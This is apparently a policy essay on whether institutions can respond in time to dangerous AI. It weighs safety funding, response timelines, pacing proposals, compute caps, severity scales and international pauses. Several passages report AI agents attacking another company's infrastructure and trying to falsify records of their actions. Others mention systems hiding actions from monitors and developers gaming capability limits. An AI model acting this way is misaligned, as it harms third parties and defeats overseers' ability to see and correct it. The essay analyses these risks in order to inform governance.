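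| February 2025 | Open Philanthropy | About $40 million for technical safety research | A long-standing priority of the foundation |
| October 2025 | OpenAI's foundation | $25 billion for health and "AI resilience" | Part of the company's restructuring |

The British case best shows how alarm can affect a budget. When the government announced the taskforce's £100 million, it emphasised building and adopting AI in Britain. Over the next few weeks Geoffrey Hinton left Google, and hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. By the summer the taskforce was concentrating on the risks, and in November it became the AI Safety Institute. So the warnings probably didn't create the funding, but they had a good deal to do with how it was spent. The taskforce was also still half-formed, and people can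 redirect such programmes when a political opportunity arises.

OpenAI's promise shows how easily a commitment can lapse when no outside body can enforce it. Tan notes that the company disbanded the team in May 2024, after its two leaders resigned. *Fortune* reported at the time that the team had never received the promised computing power.

All of these sums except the last are tiny beside spending on AI capability. Open Philanthropy, then the largest charitable funder of AI safety, spent about $46 million on it in 2023. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together made roughly $150 billion in capital investments that year. Much of that paid for warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, but even if only a tenth was for AI, that tenth was more than 300 times what Open Philanthropy spent on safety. By 2025 the four companies' annual capital investments had more than doubled. The $25 billion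 from OpenAI's foundation is far larger than the other safety funding, but it has no fixed timetable and also has to pay for work on curing diseases.

The growth in safety funding before 2026 can't be credited mainly to public alarm. Open Philanthropy had been making safety grants since the mid-2010s, when few voters had heard of the problem. The AI companies have also grown enormously and would have hired more safety researchers anyway, if only because customers want reliable products. Safety's share of total spending is a better measure of alarm's effect. If a company doubles its safety budget while quadrupling its spending on capability, safety's share falls by nearly half, even though the company can truthfully announce record safety spending.

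The warnings of 2026 came too late to affect most budgets for that year. The deadlines under the White House Accord cover teams, auditors and standards, but not how much a company must spend. Auditors may also find faults that nobody yet knows how to fix. If alarm does lead to more alignment research, the first good evidence will be in the 2027 budgets of governments, foundations and companies.

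## Whether correction can arrive in time

A law or safety standard can prevent a catastrophe only if it takes effect before the catastrophe becomes unavoidable. So the last premise of the optimistic argument could be false even if people see the danger, believe it is real and demand the right policies.

### The timing condition

After the first clear warning, people have to notice it, become alarmed, decide what to do, put the decision into practice and fix the underlying problem. If each step starts only when the previous one ends, correction comes in time if

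notice + alarm + decision + implementation + fix < W

where W is the time from the first clear warning to the point of no return. W is usually shorter than the takeoff, because the warning may come some way into it and the point of no return may come before it ends.

The table gives invented durations for an improvised response and a prepared one. In the prepared response, governments and companies have already agreed what will trigger action and what that action will be, so they don't have to wait for public alarm.

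| Step | Improvised | Prepared |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 1 month | 1 week |
| Alarm | 1 month | Not needed |
| Decision | 3 months | 1 week |
| Implementation | 4 months | 2 weeks |
| Fix | 6 months | 6 months |
| Total | 15 months | About 7 months |

Even the improvised response is quick by recent standards. OpenAI took about eight weeks to connect its agents with the Hugging Face break-in after first seeing their forbidden behaviour. The 1962 drug law took 87 days from newspaper story to signature, although Congress already had a bill. Most of the draft SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. The six months for a fix is a guess, and a hard alignment problem might take years to solve.

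If W is two thirds of the takeoff, people have 12 months to respond in an 18-month takeoff. The improvised response arrives three months too late, while the prepared one arrives with about five months left.

In a three-month takeoff, W is two months, and neither response is fast enough. But the prepared response completes its first four steps in four weeks. If the agreed measure is to halt development, researchers can then look for a fix while the takeoff is paused.

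In a one-week takeoff, W is less than five days, and the prepared response would still be at its first step. Only measures already in place could help, such as monitoring that shuts a system down automatically or alignment methods that work the first time.

Setting W at two thirds of the takeoff is generous if progress accelerates. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan models an 18-month takeoff in which AI takes about 15 months to get halfway from automated coding to surpassing human scientists. A warning from a system at the halfway point would leave three months at most. By the same formula, a warning at the quarter point would come after about 11 months and leave seven. A warning would leave a full year only if it came from a system that had barely progressed beyond automated coding.

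The steps can also overlap, which saves time. Researchers can work on a fix while legislators argue, and a company can repair its own model before the public hears about the fault.

### The response to the Hugging Face attack

The events of 2026 give a rough idea of how far AI advances while institutions respond. The table applies METR's doubling time for time horizons, 3.6 months (about 110 days), to the period after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on 21 July.

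| Date | Event | Days since disclosure | Growth in time horizons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2026 | White House Accord | 70 | 1.6 times |
| 31 December 2026 | Companies due to have hired auditors | 163 | 2.8 times |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum standards due | 194 | 3.4 times |

At this rate, if the best model in July could manage a 10-hour task, the best one at the end of January could manage a 34-hour task. Employees at OpenAI had seen some of the behaviour by about 26 May. The minimum standards take 250 days from then, long enough for time horizons to grow almost fivefold. Meeting the standards will give the companies better controls on their models, but the models may still have the tendencies that caused the attack.

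Time horizons measure only ability, mostly on software tasks, so these figures don't mean that AI becomes 3.4 times as dangerous. Danger also depends on what the model is trying to do, what it has access to and how well people are watching it. OpenAI's models became far less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions, although their underlying ability was the same. Danger can also rise suddenly when a system crosses a threshold, such as being able to hide its actions from its monitors, so one doubling of the time horizon could add no risk while another could add nearly all of it.

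### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced a correction that no particular incident had prompted. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical employees moved from developing capabilities to other projects, including alignment. Amodei could extend the delay if progress by January disappoints him, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

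Amodei called six weeks very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

The estimate is so low because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Its staff can keep running experiments with the models they have, and the January run can use whatever they discover in the meantime. The main loss is the help that the new model would have given to later research if it had arrived six weeks sooner. A simple sum, much cruder than Lifland's model, shows how small this loss can be. If the new model would make research 6% faster, then 42 days of research without it would have taken

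42 ÷ 1.06 ≈ 39.6 days

with it, so the company loses about 2.4 days.

Lifland thinks his model slightly underestimates the delay. The delay would also be much closer to six weeks if the next AI model were the first dangerous one, since nobody could have that model until the run was over. The estimate measures only lost time. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to prevent a theft of the weights or to find a fault in its alignment training, the benefit could be large even if capabilities arrive almost on schedule.

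### How much time other measures would buy

Amodei also proposes a law that would bar companies for 60 to 90 days from using a much more capable new model to improve future models. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Larsen and Dean, also of the AI Futures Project, instead propose a cap on computing power. The table gives the estimated effect of each measure.

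| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks to fully automated AI research, 4 weeks to automating nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day waiting period | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months to the same milestones |
| 15% cap on computing power for capability research, from January 2027 | About a year to the intelligence explosion |

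A waiting period can delay the end of a takeoff by more than its own length because it applies again to every new AI model. Using the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are still modest because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse, during each wait. Amodei had earlier hoped that slowing down might give an extra year or two, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals wouldn't delay superintelligence that long.

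Large cuts in computing power for capability research also lengthen a takeoff relatively little. Gan assumes that a company needs four times the computing power to do this research twice as fast, and that its total supply doubles every six months. If the company halves the share it spends on capability research, from 50% to 25%, the takeoff lasts 22 months instead of 18. By his formula, a cut to 15% would extend it to about 25 months. That is seven months longer than at 50%, a little over half of Larsen and Dean's estimate. Larsen and Dean think a year would probably be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that time to negotiate something more durable.

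Caps and waiting periods work well together. A cap slows research as soon as it takes effect. A waiting period matters more when progress is fast, because a two-month-old model is then further behind the newest one. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) slightly favours caps but recommends both if politicians will accept them.

### Deciding in advance

People can also save time by settling arguments before an incident. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, has proposed five severity levels for loss of control over AI. IST's *Q&A* (2026) with the designers distinguishes Level 3 from Level 4 by whether people can still reverse the situation. They can at Level 3, but at Level 4 that ability may be breaking down, and the AI may be hiding its actions, doing real harm or working against its safety controls.

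The Hugging Face attack would be hard to place on this scale. Agents harmed another company and tried to falsify records of their actions, which suggests Level 4, but OpenAI regained control, which suggests Level 3. If a government had attached emergency powers to Level 4, lawyers could have argued for weeks over whether those powers applied. Testing the scale on past incidents would expose such gaps while there was still time to close them. The scale's central question, whether the situation can still be reversed, is also the hardest to answer during a crisis, because a system that conceals its actions may make an irreversible situation look reversible.

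Some proposals tie the response to test results. Amodei, quoted in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), wants to block companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". He prefers this to limits on computing power because it rewards companies for making their technology safer. Lifland agrees that governments should have the power to block models, but thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature to avoid disputed judgements.

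OpenAI's Pachocki has suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, which developers would agree not to cross until people understood and could monitor AI well enough. A numerical limit leaves less room for argument than a judgement about safety. But Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that developers could game such a limit. For instance, a very capable model that never used the letter Z would do badly at predicting ordinary text, so it might pass as a weaker model.

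#### Emergency laws

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, sets out several options for the American government and argues that the government could already order a slowdown with little preparation. A reader objected on the project's blog that no existing law clearly allows this. Agencies usually need 12 to 24 months to write a rule, and the reader estimated that an enforceable rule under a new law would take four to six years.

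Past crises give reasons for both optimism and pessimism about how quickly governments can respond. Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the September 11 attacks, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on company accounts about eight months after Enron went bankrupt. The Dodd-Frank Act on banking came almost two years after Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, and regulators then spent years writing the detailed rules. An emergency bill can evidently pass in weeks, but only if it relies on existing officials and powers.

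Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects governments to try to slow AI at some point, and warns that they will use a flawed method if nobody has worked out a good one. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, argues that if the leading company fails to solve alignment during the takeoff, people may need to impose a pause or a drastic slowdown within 6 to 12 months. He thinks lobbying Congress or the president for this would be worthwhile mainly if there were an incident roughly ten times as severe as the Hugging Face attack. Advocates would then need a bill ready, since drafting one could take up most of the available time.

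#### Knowing what the computers are doing

Almost any slowdown requires a way to check what companies do with their chips. A company could obey a waiting period in its main data centre and break it in another that nobody inspects. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) therefore proposes that companies regularly report how much computing power they use for customers, for safety research and for capability research, and that independent auditors check the reports.

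Auditors need time to learn how to do this, so an emergency is a bad time to start. One signatory of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) wrote more generally that people can manage the risks only if they build tools for slowing AI "before we need them".

### When delay lowers the risk

More time helps only if people use it to make AI safer faster than the existing systems can do harm. Gan's model separates two sources of danger. State hazard comes from having a system of a given ability in use, and it accumulates every month. Step hazard comes from training a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows, so it accumulates only as ability rises. In the model, the danger at any moment is

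(state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the normal rate adds about 1.03 to S, which reduces the danger at every later level to about 36% of what it would have been.

A pause stops the step hazard and gives S time to grow, but the state hazard continues. So a month's pause lowers total risk if it removes more danger from the later stages than the state hazard adds during that month. With Gan's parameters, a month of research removes about 8% of the danger still ahead.

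The next table uses those parameters to estimate the effect of a one-month pause at three points in a takeoff that would otherwise carry a 75% chance of catastrophe. The estimates assume that state and step hazard are equal at every level, and they ignore growth in computing power during the pause. The hazard figures are cumulative, and a total of 1.39 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe.

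| When the pause happens | Hazard added during the month | Hazard removed later | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.002 | 0.11 | 72% |
| Halfway up the capability scale | 0.05 | 0.09 | 74% |
| Nine tenths of the way up | 0.36 | 0.03 | 82% |

An early pause adds little risk because the systems are still fairly safe and nearly all the danger lies ahead. A late pause can make matters worse, since people spend an extra month with a very dangerous system and have little left to gain from the delay.

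The late figure depends on two doubtful assumptions. Gan counts danger only until AI surpasses human scientists, as if finishing the takeoff made people safe, which favours hurrying through the last stage. The calculation also assumes that the dangerous system stays in use during the pause, though people might be able to switch it off. Still, if researchers learn nothing useful in the extra time, S stays the same, and a pause that leaves existing systems running only adds exposure to them.

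Gan set the value of safety research in the model to match a guess by the AI Futures Project that a strict licensing regime would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. So we can't use the model to estimate how much a month of delay is worth, only to work out what else would follow if the guess were right.

#### Moving AI labour to safety

AI systems that do research run on chips, so a company that gives safety research more computing power also gives it more AI labour. It can start doing this without slowing capabilities. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, finds that if companies take the computing power from customers and concentrate it early in the takeoff, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial chance is lower.

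Extra computing power brings diminishing returns, so in the model, raising safety's share of it from 5% to 25% makes safety knowledge grow only 1.6 times as fast. Lifland is even more sceptical, doubting that people are a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence with high confidence, even if AI speeds up the research. A company would also have trouble checking alignment research done by a system it didn't trust.

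#### One company or all of them

In the model, catastrophe is much less likely if all the companies slow down together. Three rival companies finish the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they follow a common rule that serves their joint interests, the takeoff lasts 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%. By Gan's formula, though, a 69-month takeoff leaves less than 0.1% of computing power for capability research, which would nearly halt that research.

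One company's restraint achieves much less, because its rivals slow down only partly. The White House Accord adds audits but doesn't limit speed, so in the model it leaves the incentive to race unchanged. The rivals' partial response is the best reason to value Anthropic's delay more for its influence than for the two or three days. Amodei hopes good practice at one company will pressure the others to match it, and if a few did, that would matter far more than the original six weeks.

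### When another country keeps going

Even a rule that binds every American company might not slow China. In an example from Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a Chinese developer starts six months behind the American leader and makes about 80% of its early progress by learning from the leader's work. If the leader stops, the Chinese developer has less and less to copy as it gets closer, so it takes 12 months to catch up instead of six. A rival that depended less on copying would catch up sooner.

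Slowing down late in the takeoff could increase the risk worldwide. In the same example, a waiting period lowers the leader's own risk but raises global risk if China keeps racing, because most of the delay comes when both sides have very capable systems. Limits on computing power spread the delay more evenly across the takeoff. Lifland and colleagues add that slowing American development would also slow China, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to imitate or steal.

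The most ambitious plan for a joint slowdown is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, July 2026). The United States and China would reach an agreement in 2029, pause AI development in 2035 with AI at the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each country would declare its computing power, and inspectors would count chips and audit computing centres.

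A pause gets harder to maintain over time because chips keep improving and accumulating, so a country that cheats can catch up with the leader's paused AI sooner. In Gan's example, the follower needs 12 months to catch up at the start of a pause but less than six after two years. Catching cheating in time therefore takes more and more inspection, and after about 19 months the burden of inspection outweighs the benefit of cooperation. Halving that burden extends the limit to about 32 months, still far short of the five-year pause in *AI 2040*. These figures depend on guesses about how each government values the outcome, but anyone planning a long pause needs a way to deal with this problem.

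A more immediate problem is that the first date in *AI 2040*, a 2029 agreement, may be too late. The plan's publishers now expect AI to match the best human researchers during 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Most of the takeoff could happen before the agreement, so the plan probably needs an earlier domestic slowdown to work at all.

### Acting before the warning is clear

Since a response takes months, the surest way to finish in time is to begin before the first clear warning. The usual objection is that people would then be regulating something they don't understand. David Collingridge described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its harms. Early in the twentieth century, for example, a British royal commission thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred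 roads. By the time a technology's harms are obvious, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

Early rules for AI could miss their target just as badly. A limit on pretraining loss, for example, would do little about a model that gained dangerous abilities in later training. A bad rule could also do harm. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI now depends on heavy investment, and that a pause would probably end this investment and make it hard to restart. On this view, never building superintelligence would be worse than accepting a moderate risk of extinction. Leicht also thinks halting progress and resuming later in a weaker position would be a mistake, though he is more open to adjusting its speed.

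A small calculation shows how to weigh these costs. Suppose that unless people act, AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs 100 units. A well-informed measure would prevent the catastrophe and cost 1 unit, and there is a 50% chance that a clear warning will come early enough to introduce it. A measure adopted now would also cost 1 unit, but because people know so little, it has only a 50% chance of working.

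| Policy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5.0 |
| Adopt the early measure and never change it | 3.5 |
| Wait for a clear warning | 2.5 |
| Adopt the early measure and replace it if a warning shows it won't work | 2.3 |

Waiting is better than writing a permanent rule in ignorance, as Collingridge's dilemma suggests. But a rule that people can replace is slightly better than waiting, because it gives some protection if the warning comes too late. Collingridge similarly advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct.

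The result depends on how much loss acting early causes. In this example, the replaceable measure is better than waiting only if it causes a loss of less than about 1.3 units. Audited reports on computing power or drafting an emergency bill could plausibly stay under that limit, but a full pause probably couldn't. If the chance of catastrophe were 25% instead of 5%, the limit would rise to about 6.3 units. It would rise further if a timely warning were less likely, so someone who expects a short takeoff should accept larger losses from early measures.
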